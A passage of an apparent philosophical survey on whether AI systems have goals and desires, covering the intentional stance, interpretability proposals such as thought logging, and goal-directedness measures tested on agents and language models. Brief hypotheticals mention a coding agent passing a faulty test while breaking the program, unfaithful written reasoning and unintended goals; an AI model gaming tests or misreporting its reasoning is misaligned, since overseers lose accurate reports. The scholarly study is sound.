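Flint's worry about invented rankings also applies to target sets, because any path can be described as converging on its endpoint. *Defining optimization* compares this with the claim that every series of choices maximises some utility function. Such a function is easy to construct by assigning 1 to the series that occurred and 0 to all others. *Defining optimization* doesn't regard the objection as serious, but accepts that a good definition has to answer it.

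Disturbance tests rule out the final arrangement of Flint's billiard balls as a target, since a single nudge changes it. But after 50 games with 50 different nudges, a critic could list all 50 final arrangements and call the list the target set. Disturbances already tried can't refute a target set chosen afterwards to fit the results.

A limit on how complicated a goal may be would exclude most such lists. Consider an agent that faces 100 situations and goes left or right in each. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but there are only about two million descriptions of 20 binary digits or fewer. Even if each described a different policy, fewer than one policy in 10²³ would have a description that short. An agent that chose its directions at random would almost certainly not fit any of these descriptions.

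A limit on description length still has two problems. The length depends on the language, and anyone can invent a language with a one-digit name for a particular policy, so people have to agree on the language beforehand. The limit could also exclude real goals that are complicated, such as building a house to a hundred pages of plans.

Some very simple descriptions also fit systems that have no goal in any interesting sense. An agent that can only turn left will achieve "having turned left" from every starting point and after every disturbance. To exclude this agent, which has only one means to that end, the account needs to require the use of alternative means to the same end. The biologist E. S. Russell, whom Tugby quotes, listed this in 1945 among the marks of goal-directed behaviour.

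It also helps to write the target down before the next trial. "The bottom of the bowl" predicts where the ball will go next time, but a list of the final arrangements from 50 games doesn't usefully predict how the fifty-first will end. Writing the target down first rules out targets invented afterwards, but it doesn't help choose between targets that make the same predictions. Someone who had started the square-root program only from 1, 2 and 3 couldn't tell whether its target was just the positive root or either root.

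### Failure and conflict

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light but turns too sharply each time it corrects itself, so its swings grow wider and it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water to drink, his hand swings more and more as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. His corrections suggest that he is trying to drink, because he keeps bringing the glass back towards his mouth even though he overshoots. An observer who recorded only how these attempts ended might conclude instead that his goal was to spill the water. On a trajectory-based account, a system that always fails can therefore still have a goal, provided that it responds to its errors in the right direction.

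Ehring imagined a bird of prey that regularly wounds its victims but hardly ever kills them. Judging by this record, wounding appears to be its goal. Mayr held that a goal-directed process stops once it reaches its end point, so what ends the pursuit can help identify the goal. If the bird keeps attacking wounded prey until the prey escapes, wounding was not its goal. The case for killing as the goal is much weaker if the bird flies off after every first strike.

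Suppose a coding agent has the skill to repair a program but no permission to save its changes. It tries several commands, then asks for access, and never gets a test to pass. An investigator could grant permission in some runs. If the agent repairs the program in those runs and tries several routes in the others, its paths are good evidence that it had the same goal in both.

If the agent stops after the first refusal, the evidence is ambiguous. It may have little tendency to pursue the repair, it may also have the goal of respecting permissions, or it may have concluded that further attempts were useless. Okasha points out that people often give up or change their minds, yet most theorists count purposive human behaviour as goal-directed.

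Goals can also compete. McShea and Babcock describe someone who doesn't want to clear the pine cones from his front yard, is interrupted by a snack and a text message, and eventually clears them because he thinks he should. In other cases, the resulting path serves neither goal. A hungry mouse that smells a cat near some food might stay a metre from the food, so its path seems to lead to a bare patch of floor. An investigator can separate the two goals by removing the smell, after which the mouse goes to the food.

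This method has limits when beliefs are involved. A woman who leaves her dinner because she thinks it's poisoned follows the same path as a woman who isn't hungry. Telling both women that the food is safe would distinguish them by changing what one of them believes.

### From paths to what produces them

The ball gives defenders of the trajectory-based account a reason to appeal to internal structure only if they insist on excluding it. They can then require a sensor, but it seems simpler to accept the ball as a weak case. Blocked goals give them a stronger reason, because if a system never reaches its goal, something about its present state has to make it true that it would do so if nothing blocked it. In a thermostat with a broken heater, this could be the position of the dial, which the philosopher Frederick Adams counted as a representation of the target. *Teleology* expresses doubt that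 a thermostat literally represents anything.

Answering the trivial-target objection requires agreement about which descriptions to allow, even if we look inside the system. Missing and impossible goals, and conflicts that depend on a mistake, give the account reason to include beliefs and desires. The geometer and the woman with the dinner act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Okasha concludes that the most promising candidate for a feature shared by all goal-directed processes is an inner state that represents the end point and helps to bring it about. He doesn't require the representation to be conscious. If there is no such common feature, he thinks people may have grouped these processes together only because they all remind them of someone pursuing a goal.

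## What would make it true that a system wants something?

A desire leads to different actions depending on what else a system believes and wants, so an observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together. Interpretationists and representationalists disagree about what makes these attributions correct. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) explains the interpretationist view by comparing a desire to a character trait such as conscientiousness, which belongs to the whole person and shows in what she does across many situations. Representationalists look instead for a particular state inside the system.

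### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. Frankish describes a procedure that comes to four steps:

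1. Assume that the system is rational.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, given its needs.
4. Predict that it will do whatever is rational for a system with those beliefs and desires.

Suppose an animal is dehydrated and can see a pool. It ought to want water and believe the pool contains water, so an observer predicts that it will go there. If it has also seen a predator beside the pool, the observer predicts that it will stay away. The method doesn't predict the animal's speed or exact path.

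Dennett held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really has the beliefs and desires. He thought that the observer picks out a pattern that exists in the behaviour, not just in the observer's mind, and people can be wrong about such patterns. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), imagine an ancient thinker who believed that apples fall because they want to reach the ground. That explanation gives no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall, so it predicts almost nothing. Someone might also chat for an hour with ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, and decide that it had desires. They would be wrong, because treating ELIZA as a table of stock replies predicts its behaviour better, including its errors.

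Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances it covers and how easily people can derive predictions from it. Atomic physics would beat "she wants coffee" on accuracy and range, but nobody could use it to predict when a friend will go to a café. Other researchers have turned similar standards into formal measures.

Donald Davidson came to a similar view through language. His interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and has only the speaker's behaviour to go on. The interpreter can't work out what the words mean without assuming something about what the speaker believes, or vice versa, so must work out both together. In a passage that *AI Wellbeing* quotes, Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is "all there is to learn". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional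 Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with David Lewis's version of the problem, in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the speaker, including what happens inside the speaker's head. Researchers who study an AI system are close to the position of Lewis's interpreter.

### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald's main argument about language models concerns names. They start from a view associated with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. They add the claim that the model has no beliefs or desires and only passes on what people have written. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare has meaning because someone meant something by the original. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a sentence nobody has written before can inherit its meaning in a similar way. If a program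 replaces the name in an existing sentence and prints "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but still meaningful, because people supplied both the words and the structure.

A new name is harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, yet nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory from Saul Kripke, a speaker introduces a name by intending to refer to someone with it. If that theory is right and the name does refer to Robespierre, someone or something must have had that intention.

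Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give a model's words meaning: raters, developers, users and readers. Raters score answers during post-training, but models without this training could probably do the task too. Developers might intend the model's words to have meaning, but if two teams built the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the chatbot to produce meaningful text. Users might supply the intention, but then a randomly generated prompt with the same wording would yield a meaningless name. Readers are the most promising candidate, but they can get information from things that have no linguistic meaning. If a species of frog made a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could forecast the weather from it, but the frogs wouldn't be saying anything about rain.

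Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that the case is some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They have some sympathy with the reply that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone. The clues don't settle whether it does, since most also fit Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. A researcher could test this by restarting the conversation many times just after the clues and asking who Starlight was, ideally with clues that fit several people equally well. If the answer was always the same, it would be reasonable to say the model had meant that person, but if it varied, the model probably hadn't settled on anyone. Even a consistent answer would establish only a brief intention to use a name in a certain way, which is much less than a lasting goal.

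### A party in Smallville

The agent that planned a Valentine's Day party had a more durable goal. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, takes this example from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident consists of a language model connected to a memory file in plain English. The software records what the agent observes and uses the model to select important memories, draw general conclusions from them and write daily plans, which the agent can revise as things happen. The agent with the party in its description invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. For an interpretationist, wanting to hold a party consists of planning and acting in this way.

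The agent does equally well by representationalist standards. Jerry Fodor thought that a psychological theory deals in beliefs and desires if it posits inner states that have causal powers and contents the world can match or fail to match, and if common-sense generalisations about those states are mostly true, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. The sentence in the agent's memory about the party has a clear content, affects what the agent does, and lets people reason about the agent in the ordinary way. Fodor also believed that people think in an inner language of sentence-like symbols, and *AI Wellbeing* says of the residents of Smallville that "their language of thought is English".

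This is an easy case, because programmers designed the memory file to play the role of beliefs and desires. An investigator could delete the sentence about the party and see whether the invitations stopped. But the sentence has an effect only when a language model reads it and writes a suitable plan. To find out whether the model itself has desires, an investigator has no file to consult and must search the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for something that plays the same role.

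### What an inner state must do to be a desire

To count as a desire, an inner state has to represent an outcome and push the system towards it. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans", so finding the concepts doesn't show which proposition the system represents. Finding the whole proposition doesn't establish a desire either, since a system could represent a war because it believes one has started or because it aims to start one.

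Goldstein and Levinstein treat representation and action separately. They collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. An inner state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and come from some process of selection such as evolution or training. They argue that language models meet all five. One of their main examples is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves. The model never saw a board, but a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers can alter the activations so that they represent a black piece as white, and Chalmers reports that the model then makes moves that suit the altered board.

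A representation of the board is more like a belief than a desire. If a similar model wanted to win, altering that desire should make it play for something else, such as a draw, while its representation of the board stayed the same. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action much less conclusive, because models are so sensitive to the wording of a prompt. This sensitivity is also a problem for representationalists, who need inner states to guide behaviour steadily. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the reply that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the varied behaviour, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. That may be true, but an observer can explain almost any answer afterwards as an attempt to please the user. To support the reply, someone would have to use it to predict which answers will change, and how.

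### Reading desires from a model's internals

Chalmers proposes a long-term project that he calls thought logging. A separate system would use facts about a model's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, to keep a running list of what the model believes and wants. In his simple example of a chess program, the log records the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He thinks existing methods fall well short of this, especially for goals. Researchers can train a probe for a model's beliefs about an Othello board because it is easy to label examples with the true state of the board. To train one for goals, they would have to label examples with what the model wanted, which is what they are trying to find out. Some models mention goals when they write out their reasoning, but the written steps often misreport what produced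 the answer.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that researchers can't identify an attitude from internals without observing behaviour in many contexts. They distinguish believing something from accepting it as a basis for action. For example, a defence lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. The inner state guiding her arguments in court would look much like a belief, and a probe trained on true and false statements might not distinguish the two. But beliefs mostly stay the same from one setting to another and change in response to evidence, whereas she would drop the assumption when she left court, so her behaviour would show that she had only accepted it.

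Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions, using research on how the language model Claude writes rhyming couplets. When the model ends a line with "hat", a rhyme it didn't choose, such as "cat", can still influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence against calling the model's inner state an intention, because intentions involve commitment. Friedman and Duede answer that people with firm intentions also keep a backup plan in mind. The inner states alone don't show which description is better.

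Friedman and Duede's examples are good evidence that internal findings need behavioural ones. Friedman and Duede don't claim that researchers could do without the internal findings, and the examples aren't good evidence for that. Chalmers could accept much of this, because he already thinks that what a state represents depends partly on how the system uses it. He also finds it plausible that part of having a desire is tending to do what you believe will get you what you want.

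Christian List takes a position between the two versions in *Can AI systems have free will?* He defines desires as representations, but doesn't think researchers have to find them by examining a system's internal workings. If treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, and especially if no other explanation works, that is evidence that it really is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. List thinks there are therefore good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. He answers the objection that they are really just running algorithms by arguing that people are biophysical systems at one level of description, yet political scientists still need beliefs and desires to explain how people vote.

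List also has a test for whether a mental state makes the difference to an action. The action should not happen without the state, and should still happen with it in similar circumstances. An investigator could try this on a coding agent by changing only the goal in its prompt, and then by keeping the goal and changing irrelevant details. If the agent's actions follow the goal in both kinds of trial, the goal probably explains them better than a list of activations would.

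### Does a thermostat want the room to be warm?

If a system has desires whenever it is useful to attribute them, too many systems may have desires. People can predict what a thermostat will do by assuming that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. *AI Wellbeing* gives Dennett's reply to this kind of worry, which is that the intentional stance has to explain a system better than we could by treating it as a physical object or as an artefact (the design stance). Anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict it well from the design stance.

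Frankish reports that Dennett also gave a more generous reply, which grants the thermostat a very thin desire. The thermostat can't distinguish rooms from anything else, so it doesn't believe that the room is too hot. At most it believes that "the something is too something" and acts to change that. Chalmers similarly says that a thermostat has goals in a sense that doesn't require a mind. This is much like accepting the ball in the bowl as a weak case of having a goal, and it has the same drawback. People learn very little from being told that a system wants something. Lederman and Mahowald are comfortable with this. They note that fish have beliefs and desires on many philosophical theories, and that few people worry about superintelligent fish.

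The stricter reply has a problem, because whether the intentional stance works better than the alternatives depends on who is making the prediction. If new tools made a language model as easy to predict as a thermostat, the model would seem to lose its desires even though nothing in it had changed. Lederman and Mahowald expect explanations from such tools to remain about as unwieldy as neuroscience. Dennett's claim about patterns is a safer answer, since a pattern in a system's behaviour doesn't disappear when someone finds another way to predict that behaviour.

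### Knowing which goals are likely

In Dennett's third step, an interpreter works out what a system ought to want, given its needs. Richard Ngo has objected that the interpreter must already know which goals are likely. Observers know that animals need water, but they have no comparable knowledge about a new kind of AI system.

Frankish applies the third step strictly to ChatGPT. He asked it questions about the novelist Balzac's wedding, including where the bride had been that day and where a fan should go to visit the town where it took place. He argues that the only practical way to predict the answers is to attribute to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. By that standard, the model has millions of beliefs. But it has no needs that informing or advising people could serve, so Frankish sees no reason to say that it wants to do either. He attributes only one basic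 desire to it, the desire to play what he calls the chat game, which aims to produce responses that would be cooperative in a human conversation.

It isn't clear that wanting should depend so much on needs. A chess computer has no needs either, yet Frankish is willing to say it wants to play chess, because this helps predict its moves. By the same standard, a coding agent could want the tests to pass. He also says that people have more desires than a chatbot because their speech fits into a great deal of other behaviour. A coding agent edits files and runs programs, so by his reasoning it would seem able to have more desires than the chatbots he was discussing.

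Ngo's objection is still serious in practice. Developers know what they rewarded and users know what they asked for, so both can suggest good candidate goals. But an interpreter who considers only these candidates will miss a goal that nobody intended, at least until her predictions start to fail. Lee and McShea's formulas have the same limitation. In both cases the difficulty is finding out what the goal is, and a system could have a goal that nobody has thought of.

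### Different beliefs and desires, same behaviour

Even with a complete list of candidates, behaviour may fit several packages of beliefs and desires. Suppose a coding agent has changed a program and can run the tests once more before handing it over. Let p be the probability the agent gives to having broken something, L the loss it attaches to handing over a broken program, and c the cost of running the tests. If the tests catch every fault and repairs cost nothing, a rational agent will run them when:

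p × L > c

Suppose a researcher raises the cost c of running the tests and finds that the agent stops running them once c goes above 5. She can conclude that p × L is 5, where p is the probability the agent assigns to a fault and L is how bad it considers a fault to be. But she can't tell from this whether the agent thinks a fault is quite likely and cares moderately about it (p = 0.5, L = 10) or thinks a fault is unlikely and cares a great deal (p = 0.1, L = 50).

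She can tell these apart by changing what the agent believes. If she convinces it that the program is definitely broken, p becomes 1. An agent that cares moderately will then pay up to 10 to avoid handing the program over, and one that cares a lot will pay up to 50.

Other pairs of desires and beliefs are harder to tell apart. A chess program that plays for checkmate may want to win and believe that checkmate wins the game. It would make exactly the same moves if it wanted to lose and believed that whoever gives checkmate loses. If someone told it the real rules and it kept playing the same way, a determined critic could say that it hadn't believed them.

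Dennett's second step rules out the odd pair, because a program with experience of thousands of games ought to know how they end. Davidson similarly told interpreters to assume that a speaker is right about most things. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, warns that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy all such rules equally well. A thought log would then have no unique series of beliefs and desires to recover, and its entries would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that philosophers must either reject interpretationism or justify stricter rules.

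Chalmers agrees that the way a system uses a state often doesn't settle the state's content, and notes that many theories now also consider what the state carries information about. If the coding agent had an inner state that rose and fell with the chance of a fault, the researcher could read p from it and calculate L. This is a good answer where such a state exists, but it requires looking inside the system, so an interpretationist who adopts it moves some way towards representationalism. A strict interpretationist could instead accept that when two packages fit all possible behaviour equally well, there is no fact about which is correct. This is no problem for someone who only wants to know what the system will do next, since both packages make the same predictions.

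### Imitating people who want things

Language models learn from text by people who wanted things, so a model will often write as if it wanted things too, whether or not it does. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions behind human speech. In their example, someone asks a woman called Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the question, remembers which train to take and wants to answer sincerely, and this explains what she says. A language model calculates which tokens are likely to come next and picks one partly at random. They argue that if it has any intention, it is only to predict the next token. On their view, when a model writes the name "Marion Starlight", the name doesn't refer to anyone, because the model can't have intended it to.

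Part of Hattangadi and Schoubye's case is that the word "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. That is true of the vector a model starts with, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates a word's vector based on the words before it, so the vectors for the two meanings can come to differ. The argument from training is also weaker than it looks, because post-training can reward results as well as predictions. And attributing a desire to predict the next word would hardly help an interpreter because, as Frankish points out, she would also have to attribute extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words.

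An interpretationist can add that a pattern of behaviour may be real even if imitation explains how it arose. Whether it amounts to a desire depends on how far it extends. For example, an actor playing a thirsty man stops looking for water when the play ends. A model's writing "I want the tests to pass" is weak evidence of a desire, because programmers often write such things. The evidence is much stronger if the model keeps working towards that result in situations unlike any in its training text, using methods that a programmer wouldn't think of.

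### The queen that comes out early

Dennett gives the example, which Frankish repeats, of a chess computer that thinks it should get its queen out early. Suppose this description is an excellent guide to the computer's games, and when an opponent blocks the queen's usual route, the computer finds another. Its programmers search the code and find rules about attacking pieces and controlling squares, but nothing that represents an early queen move as something to achieve. The habit comes from all the rules working together.

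An interpretationist would say that the chess computer wants to get its queen out early. Frankish stresses that, on Dennett's view, a desire can be implicit in how a system is organised without being encoded in any part of it. Fodor would have to say that the computer has no such desire, because no inner state has the right content. The two sides could agree about every move and every line of code, so watching more games wouldn't settle their disagreement. But a thought log that listed only encoded goals would not mention getting the queen out early, and anyone who relied on it would be surprised by the computer's openings.

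## Can the usefulness of attributing a goal be measured?

For an interpretationist, a chess computer wants to get its queen out early if that description predicts its games well enough. Several groups of researchers have tried to replace "well enough" with a number. They had worked out the main ideas by the end of 2024. Since then, others have adapted those ideas to language models or questioned whether the number measures anything about the system itself.

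### Predicting a mouse

A mouse stands between two squares, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on either. The mouse can smell where the cheese is, and it moves to one square or the other. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use this case to introduce maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They follow Dennett in holding that an observer may attribute a goal when doing so helps her predict behaviour, and they measure how much it helps:

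MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( ln π*(D | S) − ln(1/n) ) ]

D is a decision, S is what the agent observes before making it, and n is the number of options. π* is a policy that the observer uses as a model of the agent, so π*(D | S) is the probability this model gives to the agent's actual decision. ln(1/n) is the corresponding log probability for someone who gives every option the same probability. Σ adds up the differences over all the agent's decisions, and E averages over the situations the agent meets when it follows its own policy. "Max" means that the observer uses whichever permitted model predicts best.

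The permitted models depend on the goal she is testing, which she writes as a utility function. For each average utility that some policy could earn, she takes the most random policy that earns that average. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This way she assumes only how good the mouse is at getting cheese. The set includes models of clumsy cheese-seekers as well as expert ones, because a clumsy mouse can have a goal too. When there is only one decision, each model gives an option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how rational the agent is. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it nearly always chooses the best option.

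Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese nine times in ten. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best model has a β of about 1.1 and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the mouse going to the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.33, compared with ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for random guessing. The difference is 0.37 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

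| Chance of going to the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

MacDermott and colleagues suggest interpreting the score as an amount of evidence. If the mouse makes ten trips and reaches the cheese on nine, that record is about 40 times as probable under the best model as under coin tosses, and 40 is about e^(10 × 0.37). Longer tasks allow more evidence to be collected, so their maximum score is higher. For example, twenty choices between two options can yield up to 13.9 nats. Scores from tasks of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

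The score doesn't change if the observer doubles all the utilities or adds a constant to them, which matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. An agent scores zero for any goal that its decisions can't affect.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of the measure. A mouse that flees from the cheese nine times in ten scores as much as one that seeks it equally often, because "it avoids cheese" is just as good a basis for prediction as "it seeks cheese". Similarly, a coding agent might have to choose between a repair that works but fails a faulty test and a change that passes the test but breaks the program. If it breaks the program nine times in ten, it scores 0.37 for passing tests and also 0.37 for making the program work. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction that anyone using the measure for safety would want, which is to make the score negative for any agent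 that does worse than chance.

### When nobody knows the goal

An observer who suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is can choose the variables the goal might concern and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. For the mouse and the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try, since the mouse could prefer cheese, prefer its absence or be indifferent. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and train it until the predictions stop improving. Training can stop before it reaches the highest score, so the result is only a lower bound.

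They also prove that if an agent's actions affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. An investigator therefore doesn't have to watch a system for years to find evidence of a long-term goal. But for the same reason, MEG can't distinguish an end from a means that always serves it. A coding agent that cared only about its user's approval, and could win it only through the test results, would score at least as high for the test results as for the approval.

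MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a simulated grid of 40 squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. An agent that followed the best possible policy scored 37.8 nats when the goal was one square. When they extended the goal to two, three and four squares, the scores for the true reward were 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They explain the general fall by noting that many policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. This doesn't easily account for the small rise between three and four squares.

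The search over utility functions gave between 32.1 and 35.4 in all four cases. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. In the one-square case, the search found 34.3 but missed a better answer, since the true reward would have given 37.8.

In a separate experiment, an agent that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. This is probably partly because the models make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. The goal that best predicts a careless agent's actions may therefore be quite different from the one its designers rewarded.

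### Random guessing is easy to beat

MEG gives the maximum score for keeping the room at 20 degrees to a thermostat that always switches the heating the right way. A ball in a bowl also gets the maximum score if the observer treats the direction it rolls as a decision. MEG requires the intentional stance only to predict better than guessing, whereas Dennett's stricter reply about thermostats required it to predict better than the physical or design stance.

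Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe an older method that comes closer to Dennett's requirement. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues compared two mixtures of hypotheses about a system, one made up of agents that pursue many different goals almost optimally and the other of "devices", which are rules for turning inputs into outputs. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. A simple device would predict the thermostat very well, so the method need not classify it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

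Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, took a different, causal approach. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If someone rearranged a maze so that a left turn led away from the cheese, a mouse would learn to turn right. But a ball rolls downhill whatever is at the bottom, and a simple heating thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead would still switch it on when the room was cold.

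The definition matches most people's intuitions better than MEG does, but it is harder to apply. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the investigator must first label some variables as mechanisms, meaning facts about how the maze works rather than events on one run through it. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in the mouse example only if these labels are supplied, although the causal structure is the same either way. The result is also a yes or a no, not a degree. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that changing how the world works has one clear advantage over MEG, because it may separate a real goal from something that merely accompanies it under normal conditions.

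Xu and Rivera start from the thought that a goal-directed policy is one that a randomly chosen goal would be likely to produce. They compare three ways of generating a policy:

1. Pick a policy at random.
2. Pick a reward function at random, then pick a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
3. Do the same with a sparse reward function, which gives rewards in only a few places.

The goal-directedness of a policy is its probability under one method of choosing policies divided by its probability under a less demanding method. Suppose a maze starts with a fork, where one path leads to a dead end and the other to a second fork with two more endings. There are four policies, so the less demanding method, picking one at random, gives each a probability of 1/4. The other method gives the three endings random rewards and picks a best policy, choosing at random if there is a tie. The dead end has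 the highest reward a third of the time, and the two policies that go there differ only in what they would do at the second fork, so each has a probability of 1/6. The two policies that head for the second fork each have a probability of 1/3. Their goal-directedness is therefore 4/3 each, compared with 2/3 for each of the other two.

Computing such ratios exactly is impossible in a large environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If the classifier assigns probability p to the more demanding method, the ratio is p/(1 − p). They generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and solved half of them for random rewards. The most useful feature was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state, followed by how many states it could go on to reach. Earlier research had linked the same features to seeking power.

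The maze also shows a weakness in the measure. An agent that really wants whatever is in the dead end gets the lower ratio, however skilfully and persistently it goes there, because few goals lead that way. The measure gives higher ratios to agents that keep their options open. Keeping options open may well be what safety researchers should worry about most, but it isn't the same as having a goal.

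Xu and Rivera extended the idea to the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on maths problems with a signal from every token and others with a signal from only one random token per text, as an analogy to sparse rewards. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart from their internal activations, even when the models had trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. The result shows that a training method leaves detectable traces, but it is much less clear that those traces have anything to do with goals, since all the copies were learning to predict text.

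### Effort and ability

A mouse may miss the cheese because it has little desire for cheese or because it has a poor sense of smell. Suppose two mice each reach the cheese eight times in ten. One can always smell where the cheese is but doesn't always go there. The other always goes where it smells cheese, but its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time. An observer who records only where the cheese was and where each mouse went will give both mice the same score, 0.19 nats.

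Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that separates the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal":

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result that the model's abilities allow − random result)

The mouse with the poor nose scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1, since it does as well as its nose allows. The mouse with the perfect nose scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

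Everitt and colleagues gave language models four tasks in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high:

- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with a typical error of 10%. The model may measure as often as it likes.
- Say how to divide blocks of known heights into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- Plan two such towers and build them, while a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the task.
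- Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

They estimated abilities by giving the models parts of each task separately. For the tallest tower, they asked a model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers, using the blocks the model would have chosen if it had measured every block with errors of that size. Suppose there are four blocks, and two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated towers average 16.8 centimetres and the model's actual towers average 16.2, the model scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

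The experiments, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and the results were too uncertain to rule out a full score for either. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when the whole task was to find a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so.

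The scores compared each model's performance with what its separate tests predicted, so a model could score high without fully succeeding at a task. No model built the equal towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on that task because they built about as well as predicted. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to order but did no better than the others when it also had to plan, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This ranking also mostly matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it collapsed, which is a fairly direct test of persistence.

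To check whether the models had simply lost track in a long text, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't come close to closing the gap.

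The consistent ranking is the best evidence so far that a score of this kind reflects a stable feature of a model, but it comes from a single simulated world. If a model is as careless with a single block as it is with a tower, the method will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. A low score is also ambiguous. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be balancing two goals rather than pursuing one of them weakly. Everitt and colleagues also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, which leaves out the unintended goals that worry safety researchers most.

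### Can such a score be objective?

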